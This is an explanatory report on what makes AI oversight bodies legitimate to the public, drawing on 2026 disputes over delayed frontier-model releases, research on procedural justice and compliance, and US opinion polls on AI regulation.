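# What makes AI oversight institutions legitimate in the eyes of the public

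## What public legitimacy means and which bodies oversee frontier AI

The public legitimacy of AI oversight is the extent to which people think oversight bodies are entitled to do their work. An oversight body is any institution, public or set up by a company, that tests, licenses or audits frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) or can hold them back. These bodies depend on other people's cooperation. A testing institute needs developers to hand over their models, and a rule that delays a release depends on customers not trying to get round it. Research on AI oversight is recent and thin, so much of the relevant evidence comes from older research by psychologists, political scientists and lawyers on why people go along with courts, police forces and regulators.

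### A delayed release

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, a family of models whose largest, Sol, was the company's strongest to date. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, each with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

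OpenAI complied with the request because it saw this as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company also wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and people who defend computer networks.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had received an order rather than a request like OpenAI's. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* (2026), the company cut off everyone because it could not separate citizens from non-citizens among its users. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that government should be able to block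 unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, between the two episodes. Its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that about 80% favoured giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk". That wording assumes a risk has been found, whereas Anthropic disputed the finding itself.

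OpenAI cooperated because it expected to release its model sooner, and Anthropic did so because the law required it. Most of the public supported the general idea of a power to block models, but they didn't have to give up a model they wanted. This doesn't show that anyone thought the government had the right to make these particular decisions.

### Perceived legitimacy and its neighbours

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to decide and that people should accept its decisions even when they dislike them. Feinstein (2024), in *Legitimizing Agencies*, a study of how Americans judge federal regulators, calls this sociological legitimacy and traces the idea to the sociologist Max Weber. He quotes the legal scholar Richard Fallon, who says an institution has it when the relevant public thinks it deserves support "for reasons beyond fear of sanctions or mere hope for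 personal reward". By that definition, OpenAI's stated reason does not count as a belief in legitimacy, since it amounts to hope of reward. Anthropic's compliance could have come from fear of penalties alone. Either company may have believed more than it said, since public statements made during a negotiation are also meant to influence it.

The distinction matters in practice because cooperation based on incentives lasts only as long as the incentives do. A developer that submits to testing only to release faster has no reason to continue once testing slows it down. If it thinks the tester has a right to test, it still has a reason to cooperate after a bad result.

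Normative legitimacy is whether a body deserves acceptance, whatever people believe. Feinstein calls it moral legitimacy and notes that something can be popular and still be wrong or unlawful. The public might widely trust a licensing board that the largest developers control, even though it doesn't deserve that trust. A scrupulous testing institute might also lack the acceptance it deserves, perhaps because few people have heard of it. Surveys and experiments measure only perceived legitimacy, and a design that raises it may not make a body better.

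Legality is also separate, as the GPT-5.6 case shows. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI approval, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory federal licensing of AI models. By the government's own account, the restraint worked without any legal force. The Fable 5 order was legally binding, but the company that obeyed it called it unfair. Still, Feinstein cites legal scholars who argue that lawyers' attacks on an agency's legality can reduce its public support, and that wide public acceptance tends to weaken legal objections.

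Trust is an expectation that a body will act competently and in good faith. People can trust a university laboratory's test results without thinking it has the right to keep a product off the market. They can also accept a ruling from a judge they distrust, because they think courts have the right to rule. In a survey of seven countries by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who trusted their government were no more likely than others to say that AI needs regulation, which hints at this separation between trusting a body and accepting its authority.

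Agreement with a policy is easily mistaken for legitimacy, since both produce approval. But people can dislike a decision and still consider it legitimate, and an oversight body most needs acceptance from those who dislike its decisions. Feinstein deliberately left "legitimate" undefined for his participants, so they might have applied the word to whatever they agreed with. He checked, and found that they could distinguish a policy's legitimacy from their own support for it.

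People may also judge an oversight power differently from a particular use of it. Anthropic, for example, endorsed the power to block a model but condemned one use of that power. Answers to a survey question about "government oversight of AI" could reflect either attitude.

### Fair process and welcome outcomes

Procedural justice is people's sense that a decision was made fairly, whatever the outcome. The psychologist Tom Tyler made it central to an influential theory of why people obey authorities.

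Voice, one of its components, is the chance to give decision-makers one's views before they decide. OpenAI had ample opportunity to do so. It discussed GPT-5.6 with officials for about a month before the preview, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met with the White House in early June. A small software firm that wanted the model would need a more open channel. One is notice-and-comment, in which a US agency publishes a draft rule and invites anyone to comment. Another is a mini-public, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who study a question and make a recommendation.

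Neutrality means deciding by consistent rules and facts, without bias or outside interest. Anthropic appealed to neutrality when it argued that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 could, and that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would halt essentially all new frontier releases. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who raised similar objections to the GPT-5.6 arrangement, warning that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets the government discriminate between companies.

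Transparency means letting outsiders see how a decision was made, the reasons for it, or both. Anthropic's complaint was about the reasons. It said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. An agency could address that complaint by publishing a page of test results while keeping its deliberations closed. It could also open its meetings to the public but never explain its final choice. Studies that find an effect of "transparency" may have tested either kind.

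Outcome favourability is how far a decision matches what the person judging it wanted. A security team that hoped to use Sol on 26 June lost almost two weeks, while the same procedure gave what they wanted to a hospital manager who feared that criminals would use Sol against the hospital's network. If the manager calls the process fair and the security team does not, the difference comes from the outcome. Any study of fair process has to account for this, because people may judge a process to be fair because they like its result.

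Political scientists often use another set of terms, developed largely in debates about the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation through elections and public debate. Throughput legitimacy comes from how openly, accountably and competently officials work. Output legitimacy comes from how well the institution solves the problems it exists to solve. Voice contributes mainly to input legitimacy, and neutrality and transparency to throughput legitimacy. Output legitimacy is broader than outcome favourability, so a developer can concede that a regulator keeps the public safe and still resent having its launch delayed.

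### Whose cooperation matters

Cooperation here means supporting safety rules by complying with them, admitting inspectors, reporting problems, accepting limits or backing the rules politically. Feinstein, drawing on the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, describes an agency's audience as the people it commands, the people it protects and the public at large. For frontier AI, that audience includes at least five groups.

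- Developers cooperate by submitting models before release, giving testers real access, and delaying or withdrawing a model when a body objects. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety. There is a lot of room between full and minimal cooperation. A company can hand over a model on the last permitted day with hardly any documentation and still comply.
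- Developers' staff are often the first to know that a test went badly. Their cooperation consists of answering inspectors fully and reporting problems, sometimes at a risk to their careers. They can also be on the receiving end: the Fable 5 order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.
- Users, both individuals and businesses, have to put up with refusals, delays and monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and says many users have complained that the model's safeguards are too broad. Users who think a limit has no good basis may look for a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, or move to a model with fewer restrictions.
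- Host communities are the places where companies build data centres, the computing sites that train and run the models. Residents can grant or fight planning permission, and they may have to decide whether a regulator's assurances about a site are good enough.
- Voters cooperate at a distance, by supporting politicians who create oversight bodies, fund them and leave them alone when a decision is unpopular.

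Whether perceived legitimacy produces any of this behaviour is a separate question. Lundgren and Tallberg write that people are more likely to comply with regulation that matches citizens' preferences, but they take that claim from earlier research. Their own survey recorded people's preferences and did not track their behaviour.

### Three families of oversight body

Safety institutes are bodies, usually inside government, that test models for dangerous abilities and advise on the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 before its general release, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Such an institute may have no power to stop anything, and its influence then depends on whether others believe its findings and act on them.

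Under a licensing or gating regime, a developer needs permission to release a model. A law can establish such a regime openly, with criteria and appeals, or it can develop through requests and improvised orders. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the US measures of June 2026 "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan). The White House says the process is voluntary.

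Inside an AI company, a board of directors, a trust with the right to appoint directors, or an internal safety committee can delay a product under the company's own rules. These bodies can see far more than outsiders can, but the company they are meant to restrain created them and usually pays for them, so outsiders have reason to doubt their neutrality.

All three kinds of oversight applied to GPT-5.6 at once. OpenAI judged that Sol was below the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack in the Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. The government still asked for a limited release, and a testing institute then examined the model while most customers waited for access.

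### Decisions about AI and decisions by AI

A much larger body of research covers whether people accept decisions made by AI systems, such as who gets a loan or a university place, or how a government divides its budget. Its titles often contain the same words, "AI" and "legitimacy", but when a safety institute or a board restrains an AI company, humans are making the decision. Participants in the research on AI decisions typically compare a human with a machine, and their objections tend to be about machines, for instance that nobody can follow the system's reasoning or that elected officials have given up control.

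Applying that literature's findings to oversight bodies could even get the direction of an effect wrong. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may reject an AI decision-maker and, for the same reason, welcome a body that restrains AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. The literature's methods are easier to reuse than its results, because questions that measure input, throughput and output legitimacy can be asked about both AI decision-makers and oversight bodies.

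### How to read the experiments

In a vignette experiment, randomly chosen groups read versions of a short story that differ in one feature, then judge it. Feinstein ran a set of these online with more than nine thousand participants, using stories about US agencies making rules on payday loans, truck drivers' working hours and air pollution. One group might read that expert civil servants had shaped a rule, while another read the same story without that detail, and both then rated how legitimate the decision was. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be alike in politics, age and temperament, apart from chance differences, so a gap between their average ratings is evidence that the added detail caused it. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. A gap that misses this mark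 may still be real, since the study might have been too small to detect it.

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features, each varied at random. Lundgren and Tallberg gave 14,239 people nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. In their sample task, the first proposal aims to protect people's safety, comes from government authorities and applies nationally. The second aims to strengthen innovation, comes from technology firms and applies internationally. A person who picks the first might do so because of its aim, its source or its scope. Over many thousands of random pairings, safety appears as often with technology firms as with governments, so the effect of each feature can be estimated separately.

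Researchers usually summarize the results of conjoint experiments with the marginal mean, which is the share of times people chose an option with a given feature, averaged over its other features. Lundgren and Tallberg use this measure, following *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019). When people must choose between two options, a marginal mean of 50% means that the feature made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg report a gap of 12 percentage points between safety and innovation, which puts the marginal means at about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation.

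That understates how often participants chose safety over innovation when the two were paired. In roughly 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so one proposal with that aim won and one lost, for an average of 50%. In the other pairs, participants chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. Participants also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint, so a marginal mean below 50% doesn't show that people reject a feature.

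Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose people rate an agency's legitimacy from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a chance to comment raises the average by 0.3 points. The effect is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who had that chance gives a higher rating than about 58% of those who did not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't measure practical importance. An effect of 0.2 on how promptly companies report accidents could matter much more than the same effect on opinions of a made-up agency, which may have no practical consequences.

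## The theory of fair procedure and the surveys it grew from

Research on procedural justice began in the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker asked people which ways of settling a dispute they considered fair. By early 2005, one psychology database listed almost 700 articles on the subject, according to MacCoun's review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005). Studies have repeatedly found that people who think a process was fair are happier with the result and think better of the authority, even if they lost. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much it changes behaviour.

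### Why procedure might matter

Thibaut and Walker's explanation was control, which they divided into decision control, a say over the outcome, and process control, a say over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. Two neighbours who bargain over a fence have both. In court, they hand the decision to a judge but still present their own cases. If an official investigates alone and then rules, they have neither. Thibaut and Walker described procedures like these to American students, leaving out words such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the fairest was the one where advocates for each side argued before a neutral third party.

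On the instrumental view, people want a voice because it improves their chances of a good outcome. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) found in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that having a voice makes people think they will get what they want.

The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind thought the control explanation left something out. They argued that people depend on groups that could exploit or exclude them, so they judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. They look for neutrality, good motives, and politeness and respect. Lind and two colleagues ran an experiment whose results are hard to explain by control alone. Some participants could speak before a decision, some only after an irrevocable decision, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything were only slightly less satisfied than those who spoke in time, and more satisfied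 than those who could not speak.

If fair treatment matters because it signals a person's standing in a group, it should matter less to people who don't feel they belong to the authority's group. MacCoun reports this pattern among members of minorities who identified strongly with their own group and weakly with the wider society. An American safety institute might gain less goodwill from treating a Chinese developer courteously than from treating an American one the same way, though this is only an inference from the theory.

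Lind and others later proposed that people also use fairness as a shortcut for judging authorities. People often can't tell whether a decision is correct or whether an authority deserves trust, so they judge it by whether it listened and gave reasons. From this, Van Dijke and Verboon (2010) predicted in *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects* that taxpayers with little trust in the authorities would attend most closely to how fairly the tax office behaved. The explanation suits AI oversight well, because few people can evaluate a test for dangerous capabilities. A hospital manager can't check whether a model would help attackers, but can see whether a testing institute published its criteria and answered objections.

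Lind and three other colleagues found that these judgments can guide real choices. They studied civil cases in US federal courts where the parties had to go through arbitration but could reject the award and go to trial. According to MacCoun, the parties' view of the procedure was a better predictor of whether they accepted the award than the size of the award was, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20. A standardized coefficient shows how many standard deviations higher or lower one measure is when another is one standard deviation higher and the other measured factors stay the same.

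### Fear and self-interest

The main rival explanation is that people comply when they expect to lose more than they gain by breaking a rule. The expected loss is the chance of detection, times the chance of punishment after detection, times the severity of the punishment. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping a safety test. It estimates a 20% chance that an inspector will find out, a 50% chance of a fine if so, and a fine of $50 million. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $5 million, so a developer that cares only about money will skip the test, however fairly the inspector behaves.

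Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, tested this calculation on the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes. They found some evidence that homes complied better when their managers thought detection was more certain. The perceived certainty and severity of punishment made no detectable difference. This is mildly encouraging for a safety institute that can discover problems but cannot fine anyone.

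Both explanations can be true, since a person can respect a regulator and also fear it. Researchers use surveys to estimate how much each contributes.

### Chicago and New York

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler argued that legitimacy affects whether people obey the law, separately from their fear of punishment. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and how likely they thought they were to be caught. He also asked whether they thought these acts were wrong and how they regarded the police and courts.

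*Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler's own summary of the results, reports that morality had the strongest influence on compliance and legitimacy the second strongest, both independent of the perceived risk of punishment. MacCoun adds that people's views of the authorities in the first interview predicted their later compliance better than their early compliance predicted their later views. The strong influence of morality complicates matters for AI oversight. Most people may agree that it is wrong to release a model that helps terrorists, but a deadline for submitting documents has little moral content of its own, so compliance with it has to depend on something other than morality.

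Tyler and Jason Sunshine later surveyed New Yorkers about their police. In 2001 they posted questionnaires to registered voters and analysed 483 responses, with a response rate of only 22%. In the summer of 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, they interviewed residents by telephone and analysed 1,422 responses. In both surveys, people who thought the police acted fairly were more likely to consider them legitimate. The standardized coefficients for perceived fairness were 0.62 in 2001 and 0.35 in 2002, larger than those for police performance or for how evenly the police served different groups.

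Legitimacy in turn predicted whether people said they obeyed the law, with coefficients of 0.22 in 2001 and 0.14 in 2002, compared with 0.18 and 0.06 for the perceived risk of being caught. These effects are modest, and all the factors Sunshine and Tyler measured together explained less than a tenth of the variation in compliance. Legitimacy was a stronger predictor of people's willingness to help the police (0.30 and 0.26), and strongest for their willingness to let the police use their own judgment in enforcing the law (0.40 and 0.35). If the pattern carries over to AI, seeing a regulator as legitimate would increase people's political support for it more than their obedience to it.

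All these answers came from the same questionnaires, and people may exaggerate how law-abiding they are. Tyler and Yuen Huo's research in California, which MacCoun describes, suggests that attitudes are easier to shift than conduct. When Californians dealt with the police or courts, fair treatment predicted whether they accepted the outcome with a coefficient of 0.32, but the coefficient for a direct measure of compliance was 0.06.

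### Inspectors in nursing homes

Nursing-home inspection is a closer parallel to AI oversight than street policing, because the people being regulated run organizations and officials record whether they meet the rules. In 1987 the Australian government began checking homes against 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. Teams of two or more inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, then discussed their ratings with the staff. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) followed 341 homes through two inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart, and asked the directors how fair the process had been.

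A ten-point scale combined the directors' answers about consistency, impartiality, respect for rights, the chance to get mistakes corrected, and control over the process. Directors who gave higher scores tended to be more satisfied with the inspection programme (a correlation of 0.54). Their satisfaction was barely correlated with the ratings their homes received (0.01 for the first inspection and 0.15 for the second).

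But homes did not improve more when their directors thought the process was fair. In an analysis of 192 homes, each extra point on the fairness scale was associated with 0.15 more standards met, but the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.20, so the true figure could easily be zero. The directors' expectations of detection and punishment were no better at predicting improvement. Homes did improve more when their inspectors regularly praised good work.

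Control was the only part of the scale that predicted improvement. It covered whether inspectors had let the directors give their point of view, had taken notice of it and had let it influence the ratings. The finding fits Thibaut and Walker's explanation, but it could also mean that some directors persuaded inspectors to give them better ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite doubt that, because independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed almost perfectly. But the directors answered the fairness questions after the second inspection, so a good result might have made them feel that the inspectors had listened.

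The inspectors were also unusually well regarded. About 84% of directors agreed that the inspectors had shown no personal bias, so there were few resentful directors to compare with the rest. Fairness might matter more when companies accuse a regulator of favouritism, as critics did in the GPT-5.6 case.

Official ratings can also miss the damage resentment does. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing-home trade association, who said that if homes thought a fine was unfair, they would pay it out of the budget for food or medical supplies. A resentful AI developer could likewise pass every required test but cut spending on safety work that nobody checks.

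Employees who report problems could reveal some of that, and aviation, a hazardous technology, offers a parallel. Maintenance engineers in European civil aviation are supposed to report safety incidents even when they might be at fault. A study of these engineers found that their support for the rules and authorities was more closely related to how fairly they felt treated than to how anxious they were about legal consequences. Fairness was strongest in Sweden, while legal anxiety had the most influence in Portugal. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that engineers who felt fairly treated reported more faults.

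### From procedure to cooperation

Tyler's theory is a chain of cause and effect:

procedure → perceived fairness → perceived legitimacy → cooperation

Each link between fair procedure and cooperation can be weak, and the effects multiply. Suppose a safety institute starts to publish its criteria and hear developers before it decides, and that this improves its procedure by one standard deviation and raises perceived fairness by 0.5 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of perceived fairness raises legitimacy by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of legitimacy raises cooperation by 0.3, the reform raises cooperation by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.06 standard deviations. If cooperation means how quickly developers report accidents, and reporting times have a standard deviation of ten days, the average report arrives about 14 hours sooner.

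Three links that each look reasonably strong multiply to a very small effect. If hardly anyone notices the new procedure, the first link might be 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the total would fall to 0.012. Multiplying the links assumes that each one is causal and that procedure affects cooperation only through this chain. Fairness might also make people cooperate directly, whatever they think of the authority's right to decide, which would add to the total.

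Sunshine and Tyler used the New York surveys to estimate the later links together in a statistical model. The link from fairness to legitimacy was 0.74 in 2001 and 0.44 in 2002, and the link from legitimacy to compliance was 0.25 in 2001 and 0.16 in 2002. Multiplying the two links gives about 0.19 for 2001 and 0.07 for 2002. For support for police discretion in 2002, the path from fairness through legitimacy was 0.44 × 0.34, or about 0.15, and fairness also had a direct link of 0.24, for a total of about 0.39. These figures leave out the first link, from what the police do to what people perceive. Sunshine and Tyler acknowledged that they had no record of how officers behaved.

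### Which way the cause runs

The political scientist James Gibson used the same kind of figures to argue against Tyler. As MacCoun recounts, Gibson analysed a 1987 national survey about the US Supreme Court and found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, and 0.15 between legitimacy and accepting the court's decisions. The correlation between fairness and acceptance was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance. Gibson concluded that people think the court is fair because they already consider it legitimate. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that if fairness increases legitimacy, and legitimacy in turn increases acceptance, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be 0.42 × 0.15, or 0.06, almost exactly what Gibson had found.

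The correlation can't settle this argument because it doesn't show which view caused the other. People who revere the Supreme Court may assume that it decides fairly, or they may revere it because they have seen it decide fairly. A third factor, such as an upbringing that taught respect for government, could produce both views. Statistical controls can adjust only for factors that the survey measured.

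Surveying the same people twice gives better evidence of cause and effect, since a cause has to come before its effect. Grimes did this during a dispute over the route of a new railway on Sweden's west coast, and reported the research in *Democracy's Infrastructure* (2005) and in an article, *Organizing consent* (2006). The national Rail Administration was replacing a single track with a faster double one, and residents filed appeals and refused to give up property. Grimes sent surveys to people in seven communities in 2000 and 2002, and 1,218 people answered both.

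She asked about public justification, meaning whether the Rail Administration listened, took concerns into account and kept people informed. She also asked about effective influence, meaning whether people had as much say as they wanted. Among people with equal trust in the Rail Administration in 2000, those who rated its public justification one point higher on a seven-point scale had 0.12 points more trust in 2002. The reverse effect was larger. Among people who rated its public justification equally in 2000, those with one point more trust rated it 0.19 points higher in 2002. Fair procedure seems to build trust, but people also see more fairness in a body they already trust. A new AI regulator that starts out distrusted may therefore get little credit for good procedure at first.

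Grimes thinks 0.12 is too low, because people would hardly wait two years before changing their minds. In an analysis that did not impose this delay, a one-point difference in public justification was associated with 0.33 points more trust, compared with 0.05 for effective influence. She controlled for earlier trust, how useful people thought the railway would be, and their trust in politicians and the road authority. The larger figure is more vulnerable to reverse causation, because the analysis doesn't rely on one attitude coming before the other.

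Fairness was much less strongly related to whether people accepted the route. The standardized coefficients were 0.06 for public justification and 0.08 for effective influence, compared with 0.35 for the railway's perceived usefulness. Grimes measured acceptance by asking whether people were for or against the planned route, which is closer to measuring agreement than acceptance of a decision they dislike. Kaina (2008), in *Legitimacy, trust and procedural fairness*, makes a similar criticism of Grimes's other measure and argues that trust and legitimacy are different things.

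Even a panel survey can mislead if something unmeasured changes between the two rounds, such as a scandal that damages both trust and perceived fairness. The strongest test is to change the procedure for a randomly chosen group, as later trials with police officers did. Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the evidence on policing in 2017 and again after several new studies. Both times they found no convincing evidence that getting officers to act more fairly makes people more likely to obey the law.

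### People who never meet the regulator

Most of the research behind the theory concerns people who dealt with an authority in person, such as defendants, drivers stopped at the roadside and nursing directors during on-site inspections. These people could see whether an official was listening, but hardly anyone will ever meet an AI regulator. Although OpenAI discussed GPT-5.6 with officials directly, an ordinary user could learn of those conversations only from the news.

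Most residents in the railway dispute had never met anyone from the Rail Administration, and about three-quarters named local newspapers as their most important source of information. When Grimes left out the 262 people who had met officials, public justification predicted trust as well as before. It no longer predicted acceptance of the route, though effective influence still did. So a body that explains itself can gain trust among people who only read about it, but its explanations may not lead them to accept a particular decision.

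Personal contact may matter more inside companies. In a study that gave business professionals vignettes about corporate offences, fairness and legitimacy mattered only when managers had direct contact with the regulator. If the same holds at AI developers, they would matter to the people who negotiate with a safety institute and give its testers access, but perhaps not to the engineers who hear about its demands second-hand.

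Those negotiators will often be lawyers and policy specialists, and MacCoun reviews mixed evidence on how much such professionals care about fair treatment compared with results. Lawyers and their clients both gave more weight to how the court treated them than to the money at stake. In tax audits, professional representatives also responded to dignified treatment, but the outcome mattered more to them than to the taxpayers they represented.

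The theory is therefore best supported for developers' compliance teams and least supported for users and voters. Even for the compliance teams, the closest comparison is with managers of small nursing homes, who had far less money and political influence than a frontier AI company.

### Can fair procedure pacify people?

If people are more content after speaking even when the decision has already been made, an authority can keep them quiet by listening politely and then ignoring them. MacCoun warns that the wish for a voice and respect leaves people open to manipulation and exploitation. Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, criticizes the researchers themselves. Fox argues that scholars encourage false consciousness, the mistaken belief that a system which serves one badly is just, when they treat procedure as more important than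 what people receive.

If the theory is right, AI oversight bodies could gain some undeserved legitimacy in the public's eyes by appearing fair. A company's safety board could hold public hearings and reply courteously to every letter, but still approve every release. A regulator could invite comments on a data centre after privately agreeing to the site.

One reply is that people still notice bad outcomes. MacCoun describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and David Houston in which participants who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence considered a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. *Losers' Consent in Changing Welfare States*, which followed the same people through three survey rounds, found that the quality of public services affected political trust, as did the chance to have a say. Among the 144 people whom the Swedish railway harmed most directly, Grimes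 found no sign that those who thought the procedure fair were more willing to accept the route. They did trust the Rail Administration more, which partly supports the critics, and the group is too small to rule out a modest effect on acceptance.

This reply depends on people knowing that the outcome was bad. Skitka and Houston's participants knew the defendant was innocent. Someone who uses an approved AI model usually can't know whether the tests missed a danger, and people who lack that kind of knowledge fall back on procedure as a shortcut. The risk of pacification is therefore higher in AI oversight than in a dispute over a railway, where residents can see and hear the trains.

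Another reply is that the objection applies mainly to sham procedures. A real hearing can change a bad decision, and people an authority serves badly are even less protected if it refuses to hear them. But sham and real hearings can produce the same satisfaction, so researchers can't distinguish them by surveying perceived fairness. *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, a critique of the research on policing, argues that tactics for winning compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as proof that they work. For an AI regulator, that could mean publishing which comments changed each decision and letting outside researchers check whether the models it approved were as safe as it concluded.

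## Opinion polls on who should oversee AI

Most people will judge a new AI regulator by what they already think of governments, companies and experts, and opinion polls measure those views. In US polls from late 2025 and 2026, most people want more regulation of AI, and few trust either AI companies or the federal government to decide how it develops. Independent experts ranked first in the two polls that offered them as an option. The size of these majorities, and sometimes the ranking, depends on how pollsters asked the question.

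### How much regulation people want

In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 US adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, researchers at the University of Southern California put a similar question to 2,980 Americans for a podcast about AI and data centres (*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked in the same month whether people wanted more or less regulation (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

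| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| University of Southern California, October | Government is doing too little | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |

The figure was lower in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, a monthly survey run by Harvard's Center for American Political Studies and two polling firms owned by Stagwell, a marketing company. Of 2,200 registered voters questioned online on 26–28 September, 58% said there should be more AI regulations, according to HarrisX's *Our Partnerships*.

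The gap between 58% and 76% is too wide to come from sampling error alone. The Annenberg survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so 95 out of 100 such samples would land within 3.5 points of the figure for all adults. The wording probably explains some of the gap. Someone who wants officials to enforce existing laws more strictly could say that the government does too little without wanting more regulations. The California researchers also asked about data centres, which many Americans dislike, and that may have made people more likely to favour regulation.

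Frequent users of AI hold much the same view. In the California survey, 73% of daily users said the government does too little, and Navigator found that 57% of people who love the technology want more regulation. That is mildly encouraging for an oversight body, since these people would have to put up with any delays and refusals it caused.

It is less clear that demand is growing. Navigator reports a rise of six points since December 2025. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer, which is a better way to detect change. Across the two full samples, the share answering "too little" rose from 65% to 68%, which could be chance.

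Other autumn polls had similar results on AI's pace and risks. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough.

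Few people rank AI among their main concerns. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last on a list of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Navigator found that 21% put AI among the five issues they most want the president and Congress to work on. That is three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. A politician who cut an AI regulator's budget might therefore lose few votes, even if most voters disapproved.

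### Whom people trust to decide

The AI company Anthropic (2026) paid for the largest of these polls, in which YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Asked whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43% chose independent experts, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies. The 0.6-point margin of error accounts for chance, but not for any difference between people who join an online panel and people who don't.

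Anthropic sponsored this poll and has an interest in its results. AI companies came last, which is not a result a sponsor from that industry would invent. But independent experts came first, which suits Anthropic's campaign for mandatory independent testing.

Navigator's poll a year later produced a similar ranking. People picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% included independent experts outside government and industry. A third of respondents chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines can go on sale. AI companies and an international organization, such as one run by the United Nations, got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list.

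Two Fox News polls, conducted jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, placed the industry much higher. In the first, held on 12–15 December, just after Anthropic's polling ended, 28% of 1,001 registered voters thought the tech industry itself should regulate AI, more than chose any other option (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). On 15–18 May 2026, the pollsters asked 1,002 voters how much responsibility each institution should have for regulating AI, and 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

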